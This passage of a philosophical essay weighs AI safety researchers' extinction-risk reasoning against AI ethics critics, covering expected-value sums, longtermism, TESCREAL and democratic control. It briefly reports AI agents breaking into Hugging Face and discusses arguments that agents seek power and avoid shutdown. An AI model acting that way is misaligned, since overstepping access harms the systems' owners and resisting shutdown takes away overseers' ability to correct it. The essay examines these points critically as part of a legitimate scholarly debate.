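A more careful response is to check whether the decision depends on the probability. If the programme is worthwhile at both 1% and 1 in 10,000, nobody needs to settle which estimate is right. If it is worthwhile only above 5%, everyone can see that the decision depends on a guess.

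Many estimates of extinction risk rely partly on the claim that an AI system with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that money would help with most of his own goals too, yet he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Justifying the fear of extinction requires showing that AI systems are likely to want power so badly, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the best-known mathematical results on power-seeking show this.

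Alexander Turner and colleagues showed mathematically that under most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open, so it tends to avoid being switched off. Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which the designers replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. Dreamland then contains the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. So either the danger is easy to remove or counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

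Some of Thorstad's other evidence is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence ordered to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why that would be wrong. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question reveals little about how an agent will act when pursuing a reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face despite having learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. Their behaviour was still very far from trying to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's main point stands. Nobody has yet established the premise that would justify a high estimate of the probability, though the lack of proof doesn't justify an estimate near zero either.

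### Thorstad's corrections to the sums

Thorstad has also checked the other half of the calculation, the number of lives at stake. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that extra good lives make the world better and that people should maximise expected value, then asks whether longtermists have calculated it correctly.

One mistake Thorstad finds is treating a billion years of risk as a single event. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people will live only if humanity survives ten million centuries. For that to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance, the average risk per century must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Toby Ord's estimate for this century, one in six, is about 90,000 times higher. A cut in risk that sounds minute would therefore require future generations, whom nobody alive today can control, to be almost perfectly safe.

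It is also a mistake to forget the other dangers. If people prevent one catastrophe, another may kill everyone a few centuries later. Let v be the number of lives per century and r the risk of extinction in every century. Cutting this century's risk alone by f then saves

f × v / r

expected lives. The table applies this formula to Bostrom's cut and Bostrom's population.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by a cut of 10⁻⁸ this century |
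|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 |
| 1% | About 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| None after this century | About 10¹⁶ | 100 million |

Surprisingly, pessimism about the risks humanity faces weakens the case for reducing them. A longtermist who thinks the risk is 20% every century should expect far less good from a small reduction than one who thinks it is 0.1%, because the people saved will probably have few descendants.

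The same corrections can reverse a practical recommendation. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion reduced the risk of extinction from biological weapons and accidents by a hundredth. Under the most favourable of their three models, the cost is between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad recalculates this cost, assuming a 20% total risk per century and a project that lowers only this century's risk. It rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best work in global health. Under the least favourable model, it can reach $3.1 million.

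The third mistake is assuming the population will stay large. Most demographers expect it to peak this century and then fall. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills everyone. Bostrom's reduction in risk would then save at most 300 lives. Thorstad grants that such forecasts are uncertain, and he leaves out digital minds, which might multiply much faster than people.

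Longtermists have a good reply to the point about later dangers. Many of them think that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that, if it survives, the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. If they are right, the last row of the table applies. Even someone who gives that row a 1% chance, and otherwise accepts the first, should credit Bostrom's cut with about a million lives. But almost all of that million comes from one unlikely scenario in which the cut saves a vast number of lives, so it won't persuade anyone who refuses to let such scenarios dominate a decision. Thorstad's corrections are therefore much more damaging to longtermism if people also reject fanaticism.

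The corrections reduce the expected lives saved by the funder's AI project from a billion to 500,000, assuming ten billion lives a century and a 20% risk. She still chooses the project over the 30,000 families, even if she considers a wrongful accusation as bad as a death. She now switches to the families once the cut in risk falls below about 1 in 1.7 million, compared with 1 in 3.3 billion before the corrections. A funder who counts only living people switches at 1 in 270,000, so the corrections remove most of the gap between the two funders.

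Another problem is that, even with perfect numbers, expected-value calculation can give catastrophes short of extinction very little weight by comparison. By Bostrom's figures, reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 2.5 million would be worth as much as preventing, for certain, a nuclear war that killed four billion people but left survivors to rebuild. Breakthrough Journal objects to treating extinction as the standard for AI safety. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out nuclear war as a way for AI to cause extinction because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, or even billions.

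### Where Narayanan and Kapoor draw the line

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", meaning one about as important as the industrial revolution. In October 2026 they defended expected-value reasoning about some disasters and rejected it for others. They credit effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how limited resources can do the most good, with showing how badly governments prepare for rare catastrophes.

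Their main example is pandemics. In 2019, a few months before COVID-19, a report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Since 2009, at least eleven high-level panels have recommended better preparation, but governments have not carried out most of their recommendations.

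Expected-value calculation makes the neglect of pandemic preparedness obvious. Suppose a pandemic that would kill 50 to 80 million people and cost about $4.4 trillion in lost output has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected toll is then 500,000 to 800,000 deaths and about $44 billion in lost output a year. Preparing the whole world at $2 a person would cost about $16 billion. Voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preventing one, so without the calculation it is easy to overlook people who would die in a future pandemic.

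Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to using expected-value calculation for pandemics, but they strongly object to extending it to longtermism and extinction by AI. For them, the difference is whether the danger has a well-grounded causal pathway. Scientists know how a virus spreads and what it does to hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make existing dangers of this kind worse, but they think changing an AI's goals is the wrong way to address the help it might give a bioterrorist.

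Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to multiply small probabilities by large numbers of deaths, but they object to particular inputs. That puts them much closer to safety researchers than to people who reject calculation as a way to make moral decisions. It also makes it hard to draw an exact line between the risks they would multiply and those they consider too speculative. Narayanan has taught students that attackers could take down almost the entire internet for weeks and that this could alter civilisation, though it has never happened. He and Kapoor say that Dario Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet at least deserves study. A safety researcher could ask why a scenario that begins with such a swarm becomes too speculative to multiply at the point where people lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that each further step has less evidence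 behind it, but that is a reason to lower the probability, and the expected number of deaths may still be large.

### What a calculation can excuse or leave out

Bernard Williams's objection to utilitarian calculation would apply even if forecasts were perfect. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research much more zealously. A utilitarian should tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice treats the convictions George has built his life on as one more small item in a sum, and that it attacks his integrity.

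Many people who join AI companies to make them safer reason as George's colleague does, that somebody will build the technology, so it had better be somebody careful. Jacob Coxon worked at two such companies before deciding that he couldn't go on. A utilitarian can say that wanting to avoid complicity is a selfish reason to let a more reckless person take the job. Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In another of his examples, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it, but he objected to utilitarians finding the answer obvious.

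Calculation can also make ordinary wrongdoing look permissible. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from his customers. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit into that framework. Leading effective altruists condemned the fraud and said their principles forbid such conduct. The fraud was also a terrible bet by utilitarian standards, since it ruined the customers and disgraced the causes he funded. But that objection makes the wrong depend on how the bet turned out, and his customers had a right to their money even if the bet had been a good one.

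In "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" (2015), a review of a book by William MacAskill, Amia Srinivasan argues that effective altruists ask what one person should do with her money or career while everyone else carries on as usual. They can estimate the benefit of a bednet, but nobody can put a probability and a value on a political movement that might remake society. People who rely on such calculations will therefore, in her view, tend to choose small improvements within existing institutions and leave in place the institutions that made people poor.

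Brian Berkey replied in 2018 that nothing in effective altruism rules out changing institutions, if that would do the most good. He is right about the principle, but Srinivasan's point also concerns practice, where people prefer what they can measure. Work on AI catastrophe is a partial exception to this preference. Its benefits are at least as hard to measure as those of a political movement, yet safety researchers have put large sums into it and campaigned for new laws and treaties. Critics can ask why they accept so much uncertainty about superintelligence but not about labour organising.

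Alice Crary, in "Against 'Effective Altruism'" (2021), thinks the problem lies in the standpoint. Effective altruists try to judge from no particular point of view, as if they could see everyone's well-being from above. Crary argues that people often need a particular point of view, and the feelings that come with it, to notice what is morally important. An analyst who has never lived in fear of a benefits office may record the loss of €10,000 and miss the humiliation. Because the analyst's method has no place for the humiliation, a more careful analysis won't correct the mistake. (In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 87% of the 2,513 effective altruists who responded were white and 71% were male, so the view from nowhere belongs to a fairly specific group of people.)

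The choice of units can also hide whose interests count. The $7 million value of a statistical life, for example, depends on what people can afford. Someone who earns $700 a year can't spend $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so a calculation based on willingness to pay will value her life much less than an American's. A reader who sees only the final total won't know that it contains this judgement.

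Defenders of calculation can answer that explicit numbers make such judgements easier to find. Anyone can replace the $7 million with an equal value for every life and recalculate the total. Thorstad could correct Bostrom because Bostrom had written his assumptions down. A minister who relies on intuition also gives some people less weight than others, but nobody can check her reasoning. This reply is strong when a calculation omits someone or gives them too little weight. It is less convincing against Williams, who thought that some considerations, such as a person's deepest commitments, stop being what they are when someone assigns them a value.

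### Whether safety researchers are utilitarians

These objections would matter more if safety researchers decided moral questions by calculation. Bristow and colleagues called the safety agenda mainly utilitarian, but they were describing its literature. Surveys provide some evidence about the researchers themselves, though most of it concerns effective altruists, a group that only partly overlaps with safety researchers.

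The best direct evidence comes from AE Studio, a technology company that works on AI alignment. It surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024, and Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) published the results that May in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares these researchers with about 250 effective altruists. Both groups scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, which covers loyalty and respect for authority. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion than the alignment researchers, but lower on liberty.

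None of this shows that alignment researchers are utilitarians, since the survey results don't include a question about moral theory. The write-up links traditionalism to rule-based ethics, but a civil-liberties lawyer might have little respect for authority and still believe in absolute rights. Nearly all respondents answered a post on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, so the sample probably leaves out researchers who avoid those sites. The survey is also more than two years old, and the field has changed since.

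*EA Survey 2017 Series* reports that 56% of the effective altruists surveyed in 2015 chose utilitarian consequentialism, and that the distribution in 2017 was extremely similar. Fewer than 4% chose deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results. But respondents could choose only from a short list of labels, and it is hard to tell from a label how a person makes decisions. When somebody at the Centre for Effective Altruism polled colleagues, about a third called themselves "very consequentialist". Many of the others said they leaned that way when choosing projects but not in daily life.

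Effective altruists are not necessarily longtermists, either. In AE Studio's survey, only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. On average, the effective altruists surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk, though they expected other effective altruists to say the opposite.

A more revealing study, *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025), separates two ideas often grouped together as utilitarianism. Impartial beneficence means helping whoever would benefit most, near or far. Instrumental harm means accepting harm to a few people to benefit many. The study compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. Both groups of altruists scored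 higher than the public on impartial beneficence, but only the effective altruists scored higher on instrumental harm, by a large margin (0.96 standard deviations).

The organ donors show that a person can count strangers equally without accepting sacrificing one of them for the rest. The effective altruists' score gives critics some support, especially since the movement's founding texts reject instrumental harm. But Law and colleagues warn that some respondents may have been signalling that they are consequentialists, and that the study did not measure whether respondents actually harm a few people to help many. The three groups also differed in other ways. For example, the effective altruists were mostly men and the donors mostly women.

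None of these surveys included AI ethics critics, so they can't show how much the two groups differ. No one asked alignment researchers whether they would take a 5% risk of killing everyone for a large enough expected benefit, or whether they would let an official ruin one innocent family to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Without answers to questions like these from both groups, the claim that safety researchers are utilitarians rests mainly on what some prominent ones have written.

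## What counts as a good future, and who may decide

Even someone who trusts expected-value calculation has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. Everyone agrees that an AI system killing all humans would be one. But existential risk also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and nobody can judge whether that has happened without some idea of which futures are worth having.

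### The value judgement in "existential risk"

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he had changed the last part to the destruction of its potential for "desirable future development", which makes the value judgement explicit. CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, points out that the definition refers to intelligent life rather than human life, and that intelligent life might one day be artificial.

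Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond those of anyone alive today. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. One of his crunches is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and permanently stops technological progress. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he still put them in the same category as extinction. Someone who doesn't care whether posthumans ever exist would have no reason to group them that way.

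Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that if people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom's definition would count that as an existential catastrophe. At ten billion people a century, 100 quadrillion people would have lived during that time.

The table compares Bostrom's definition with two that leave out posthumanity. The last column uses Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a global catastrophe.

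| Outcome | Potential lost (Bostrom) | Human species dies out early | At least five billion people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war kills six billion, and the survivors rebuild | No | No | Yes |
| A dictatorship rules the world permanently without mass killing | Yes | No | No |
| A fair, sustainable society never advances technologically | Yes | No | No |
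| Flourishing posthumans gradually replace humans, and nobody is killed | No | Yes | No |

A definition limited to deaths still depends on values. Someone has to choose the threshold and decide that being killed matters in a way that living under a permanent dictatorship doesn't. Bostrom noted that even his category of "bangs" assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing. But nearly everyone accepts that six billion deaths would be a disaster, whereas people disagree a great deal about posthumans.

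Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, thinks defining such a catastrophe in terms of extinction is too narrow, because it leaves out a dictatorship or collapse from which civilisation never recovers. She also thinks the definition shouldn't refer to the human species. If equally intelligent and sentient successors replaced humans, the change needn't be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She allows that even an AI takeover that ended humanity might not be one, if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives. Many people would reject that view without making a factual mistake.

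The choice of definition can reverse a policy recommendation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that otherwise humanity will become posthuman. A permanent ban on superintelligence would cut the chance of extinction to 1%, but if humanity survived, there would be a 50% chance that it never became posthuman. The ban would then reduce existential risk on the extinction definition but raise it from 10% to about 50% on Bostrom's. Two people who agreed on these invented numbers and wanted to minimise existential risk could still vote on opposite sides.

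Toby Ord tries to avoid this problem in *The Precipice* by leaving humanity's potential undefined. He wants people to make themselves safe first and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, deciding together what to do with the future, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that people need to know what they are protecting before they can tell whether they have made it safe. Ord could answer that some events, such as an asteroid strike that kills everyone, would rule out nearly every future anyone might choose. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction, but not for much else. They note that Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality may see no reason to agree.

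They propose studying the chance of extinction separately from the ethics of different futures. That would at least make it clearer what each estimate covers. They complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, though it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

### The TESCREAL argument

Cremer and Kemp object to making one vision of the future part of a scientific definition. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, object to the vision itself and to where it came from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, and their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" came out in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the institute Gebru founded, lists the seven movements:

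- **Transhumanism** aims to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits.
- **Extropianism** was a libertarian version of transhumanism, which grew up in California in the late 1980s and 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** looks forward to machines that improve themselves and transform the world.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, hopes that minds will merge with machines and spread through space.
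- **Rationalism** here means an online community that tries to reason better, many of whose members worry about AI.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the acronym.

Gebru and Torres use this history to criticise attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The ideals behind much of the effort to build AGI come from these movements.
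2. The movements' values have their roots in the British and American eugenics of the twentieth century, which tried to improve humanity by influencing who had children.
3. As a result, the racism, classism, ableism and sexism of the eugenicists are still widespread among people building AGI.
4. The systems they build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.
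5. A system meant to do everything has no defined use against which anyone could test its safety.
6. So researchers should build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols to match.

There is good evidence that ideals helped start the AGI race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the writing about AI doom that motivates today's activists also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. But ideals explain less well why the race has continued. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* mentions that Altman put the price of AGI at seven trillion dollars, and few investors need to believe in a posthuman future to be interested in a market of that size. Most people at the AI companies would probably keep working there even if they all gave up transhumanism.

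The second step is much better supported for transhumanism than for the other movements. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, two years before he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Effective altruism draws far more on Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should give much more to famine relief, and a donor who buys bednets because of that argument is not obviously influenced by Huxley.

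The third step needs evidence about people's attitudes today, and Bostrom's 2002 paper contains some that can be read for or against it. Under the heading "'Dysgenic' pressures", he considers whether less intelligent people might have more children until humanity evolves into a "less brainy but more fertile species". That was a standard fear among eugenicists, and it appears here on a list of threats to humanity's potential. But Bostrom immediately plays it down, on the grounds that IQ scores had been rising and evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. He also expects parents will soon be able to choose genes linked to intelligence. Gebru and Torres would see that as eugenics by newer means, while defenders of such choices reply that a parent's free choice is very different from the forced sterilisation that eugenicists supported.

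A more damning piece of evidence is a racist email that Bostrom sent to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in January 2023. It shows that at least one leading figure once expressed such views within one of the seven movements, but not that they are widespread among the thousands of people who build AI systems now. Showing that would require a survey comparing their attitudes with those of other engineers. The figures on how many effective altruists are white and male don't help much, since they describe who belongs to the movement, not what its members think of other people.

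The fourth step repeats the critics' structural complaint. Many of the harms are well documented, but that doesn't show that the eugenicists' attitudes caused them. A company that cared only about profit might use the same data, pay data labellers the same low wages and make the same speeches about benefiting humanity.

The fifth step doesn't depend on the history. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, highlights the objection to systems with "undefined" applications. Engineers know roughly how much weight a bridge must bear and can test whether it will, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general AI system to do, so nobody can test it for every use. Safety researchers have the same worry about agents that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

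Someone could therefore accept Gebru and Torres's recommendation while thinking their eugenics argument is wrong. But a defined task isn't enough to make a system safe or fair. A program that only designs pathogens would have a narrow task and still be dangerous. The Dutch tax office's fraud model also had a very narrow task, and officials could have tested it thoroughly against the wrong standard.

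### Replies to Gebru and Torres

Many people will object that the origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two of the most important eugenicists, also developed the statistics of correlation. Auditors now use those statistics to check whether algorithms discriminate, and few people think they should stop because of who developed them.

Gebru and Torres have an answer, because they claim that the old attitudes persist, not just that the ideas have bad origins. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, for which the evidence is thin. A more modest version is easier to defend. If someone ranks possible futures by the intelligence of their inhabitants and then learns that eugenicists ranked people in the same way, they have a good reason to check whether anything else supports the ranking.

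The movements also disagree with one another, and many effective altruists don't put longtermist causes first. In a guide to the paper, Globaïa answers that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. It reads the paper as being about the ideas driving the race to build AGI. This reading is fairer to individuals, but it makes the acronym less useful, since calling a researcher a TESCREAList no longer shows what she believes. Cremer and Kemp avoid the problem by criticising a "techno-utopian approach" that consists of three stated beliefs a reader can look for in a given text: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism.

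The last objection is that many safety researchers don't want anyone to build AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing is central to the rationalist movement, wants a global ban. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, spoke at a "Stop the AI Race" protest. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the last part of a series that Torres curated, replies that AI boosters and doomers share origins in the TESCREAL ideologies. That may well be true, but if the same ideas lead some people to build AGI and others to campaign against it, the ideas alone don't explain why anyone builds it.

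Torres could add that many doomers only want to delay superintelligence until it is safe to build, and still hope to reach the same posthuman future a few decades late. That is true of some of them, but whether it is true of a particular researcher depends on how she would feel about a permanent ban that people everywhere had freely chosen and that left them healthy and at peace. If she would call that an existential catastrophe, she holds the value that Gebru and Torres attribute to her movement, whereas if she would be content with it, she only wants people not to die.

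### Being right and being entitled to decide

Even if a small group of researchers correctly calculated which risks humanity should take, they might have no right to impose the answer on everyone else. The philosopher David Estlund put the point this way in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A financial adviser may know exactly how her neighbour should invest his savings, but she has no right to take them and invest them for him.

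Cremer and Kemp (2021) apply this to the study of existential risk. They think that choosing which risks to take must be a democratic decision, and that the researchers who now advise on it are a very unusual group. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians must be fewer still. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 who replied were men. Cremer and Kemp both worked in the field when they posted the first version of their paper, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

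They give three reasons for democracy. The first is legitimacy, because avoiding extinction is a project for the whole species and its members should have a say. The other two are predictions that a diverse public will make better judgements than a few experts, and that voters will block extreme measures. If a committee of experts turned out to be wiser and more restrained than the public, these two reasons would favour the committee.

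The claim about better judgement relies partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group made up of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem shows much less about real groups than people suppose. Democracies also have a mixed record with rare disasters. Cremer and Kemp credit them with preventing famines and making wars less likely, but elected governments have neglected pandemic preparation for years.

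The argument that voters are a safeguard is stronger. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom asked how civilisation could survive if some future invention made it easy for anyone to destroy it. His answer included constant surveillance of the whole population, possibly through wearable cameras and microphones that he called "freedom tags". His recommendation depends on such an invention being possible, which he didn't claim to know. Cremer and Kemp worry that a government would adopt the surveillance and ignore that condition. They point out that the fear of nuclear war has already led the United States to let one person, the president, order a nuclear attack.

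A longtermist can reply that researchers don't have to be representative. People who study a rare disease care about it far more than the public does, which is fine because other people study other diseases. Cremer and Kemp answer that existential-risk researchers also seek political influence, and have gained it. A think tank has carried their advice to the British government, and a report by the UN secretary-general mentions existential risk. This is a good answer, but it applies equally to AI ethics critics who advise regulators. Cremer and Kemp use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw would be unlikely to select, which could also describe professors of critical theory.

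The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, made a related case in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" (*Science*, 2023). Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes the article as an argument against a narrow technical approach. They want safety researchers to study AI systems together with the social systems around them. Lazar raised the same concern in November 2023 at a workshop he helped organise for safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability. According to Stanford HAI (2024), he said that "safety" is itself a normative goal, which people can't set well without understanding both the technology and who has power over it. For example, an engineer might call a benefits algorithm safe if nobody can hack it, while a claimant might not consider it safe until she can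 appeal to a person with the authority to overrule it.

### Calls for public control from the safety side

Many safety researchers agree that they and their employers shouldn't decide alone. The 2023 pause letter said that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". AI company employees also called for public control in a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025), whose first author belongs to the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative, proposes a framework for governing language models that includes civil society.

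These calls are hard to reconcile with the picture of a movement that wants to rule on humanity's behalf. But their supporters may value public control for its own sake, or they may support it because they expect the public to agree with them. If a well-informed public voted to build superintelligence despite a 10% chance of extinction, a researcher who still tried to stop it would be treating democracy as a means to safety. AI ethics critics face the same difficulty. If a fair and well-run citizens' assembly decided that preventing extinction should come before regulating welfare algorithms, some critics would surely say the assembly was wrong. They could still accept its right to decide, as people do when they lose an election.

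Majorities can also be unjust. An elected parliament passed the strict Dutch benefits law, for example. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a kind of democracy that treats anyone who disagrees with the majority as illegitimate. Legitimacy and concern for the worst off can therefore conflict, and someone who values both probably needs rights that no vote can remove.

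So far, companies have asked the public about fairly small things. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for how a chatbot should behave, but did not ask them whether the company should build a more powerful one. Meta has held forums on its products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) treats both efforts as promising first steps and sets out levels for judging how democratic such decisions become.

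Cremer and Kemp would like assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider policies on extreme risk before governments adopt them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions whether random selection and deliberation are enough, because a healthy democracy depends on lasting groups of citizens who organise and put pressure on governments. An assembly that meets for a few weekends can't check a year later whether a company kept its promises. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after developers commit to particular values. People also need to know what they might object to. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Rishi Bommasani suggested at the workshop Lazar helped to organise that no one can tell where the public should intervene until it has more insight into how companies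 develop AI.

### People who have no vote

National votes leave out nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to build superintelligence would give the other 96% no say.

Future people can't vote. If 100 trillion people are still to come, everyone now alive would make up less than 0.01% of an electorate that included them. A longtermist might argue that democracy among the living is therefore a kind of minority rule, and that someone has to speak for the majority. But future people couldn't choose or dismiss that spokesperson either, who might claim that they want above all to exist, or that they want a stable climate and no dictators.

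Some places have tried to represent future people in policymaking. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them. In Yahaba, Japan, officials asked some groups of residents to discuss local policy as though they were living in 2060. Those groups favoured more ambitious long-term plans than residents who spoke for themselves. The exercise works best when the town will clearly still exist in 2060, and it offers no way to count the wishes of people who will exist only if the vote goes a certain way.

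People alive today can at least try to leave the choice to later generations. Those generations could repeal a ban on superintelligence unless someone had made it permanent, but they couldn't reverse extinction and might not be able to remove a dictator with advanced AI. Someone who cares about democracy therefore has a reason to prevent a permanent ban, extinction and such a dictatorship, whatever she thinks of posthumans. Cremer and Kemp warn that even this policy isn't neutral, because nobody can keep every option open, and choosing which ones to keep again means deciding which futures are worth having.

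## Which disagreements would remain if the facts were settled

Most AI ethics critics think the danger of extinction is tiny or imaginary, and most safety researchers think it is serious. Two people with the same values would disagree too if their forecasts were that far apart, so the disagreement alone is weak evidence that the groups differ in values. A better test is to imagine that the facts were settled and see who would still object.

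### Disagreement that survives the facts

Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental, or radical, if it would persist between people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), it is essentially an empirical question how much moral disagreement is fundamental, but philosophers have mostly discussed what would follow if a lot of it were.

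In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), Richard Brandt reported that Hopi children in Arizona sometimes tied a string to a bird and played with it so roughly that it soon died, and that adults didn't object. He looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, and found none. If anything, the Hopi thought animals were closer to humans than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes to animal suffering. Michele Moody-Adams later criticised the study, and it is hard for a visitor to be sure of having found every belief behind a practice.

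In a more recent example, from the 1990s, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett sent employers in the United States letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In one version he had killed a man who had boasted in a bar about sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West answered this letter more sympathetically than employers in the North. In another version he had stolen cars, and employers' responses did not differ by region. Cohen and Nisbett attributed the Southern attitude to a "culture of honour", which many settlers brought from herding societies such as Scotland's, where a violent reputation protected a man's cattle. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that this is a plausible case of fundamental disagreement, because neither side seems to be making a factual mistake.

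They offered the example tentatively, because an unnoticed factual belief might explain the disagreement. A Southern employer, for instance, might think that a man who lets such an insult pass will become a target for others, and where everybody believes this, it may be true. One side may also not have thought the question through, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about what that would involve.

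Philosophers also disagree about which influences on a person's judgement are errors. Many treat emotion as a distortion, but Alice Crary thinks people need it to notice what matters. If a safety researcher told a critic that meeting the accused families had left her too upset to judge, she could answer that he wasn't upset enough to see what mattered. They would then be disagreeing about what an ideal judge is like, which isn't a question about AI. Self-interest is a less controversial distortion, and it affects both groups. An engineer with shares in an AI company could lose money by changing their mind, and a critic who is famous for dismissing the company's claims could lose their reputation.

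### Four imagined settlements

Nobody can give the two groups all the facts and watch what happens, because the most important facts are about the future. A thought experiment can stipulate them instead. Suppose the funder considers a wrongful accusation as bad as a death, and that her $100 million would remove one ten-thousandth of whatever risk of extinction AI poses. The four settlements are:

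- **Negligible.** The risk is one in a trillion, and 100 trillion people are still to come.
- **Near.** The risk is 10% within ten years, people can prevent it, and 100 trillion people are still to come.
- **Remote chance, vast future.** The risk is one in a million, and the expected number of future people is 10²⁴.
- **Distant.** There is a 50% chance of extinction in 200 years, when ten billion people will be alive, and 100 trillion people are still to come.

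The table shows what six value positions would then tell the funder to do.

| Value position | Negligible | Near | Remote chance, vast future | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every good life counts, including those that extinction would prevent | Families | AI project | AI project | AI project |
| Everyone who will live counts, but a life that never begins is no loss | Families | AI project | Families | AI project |
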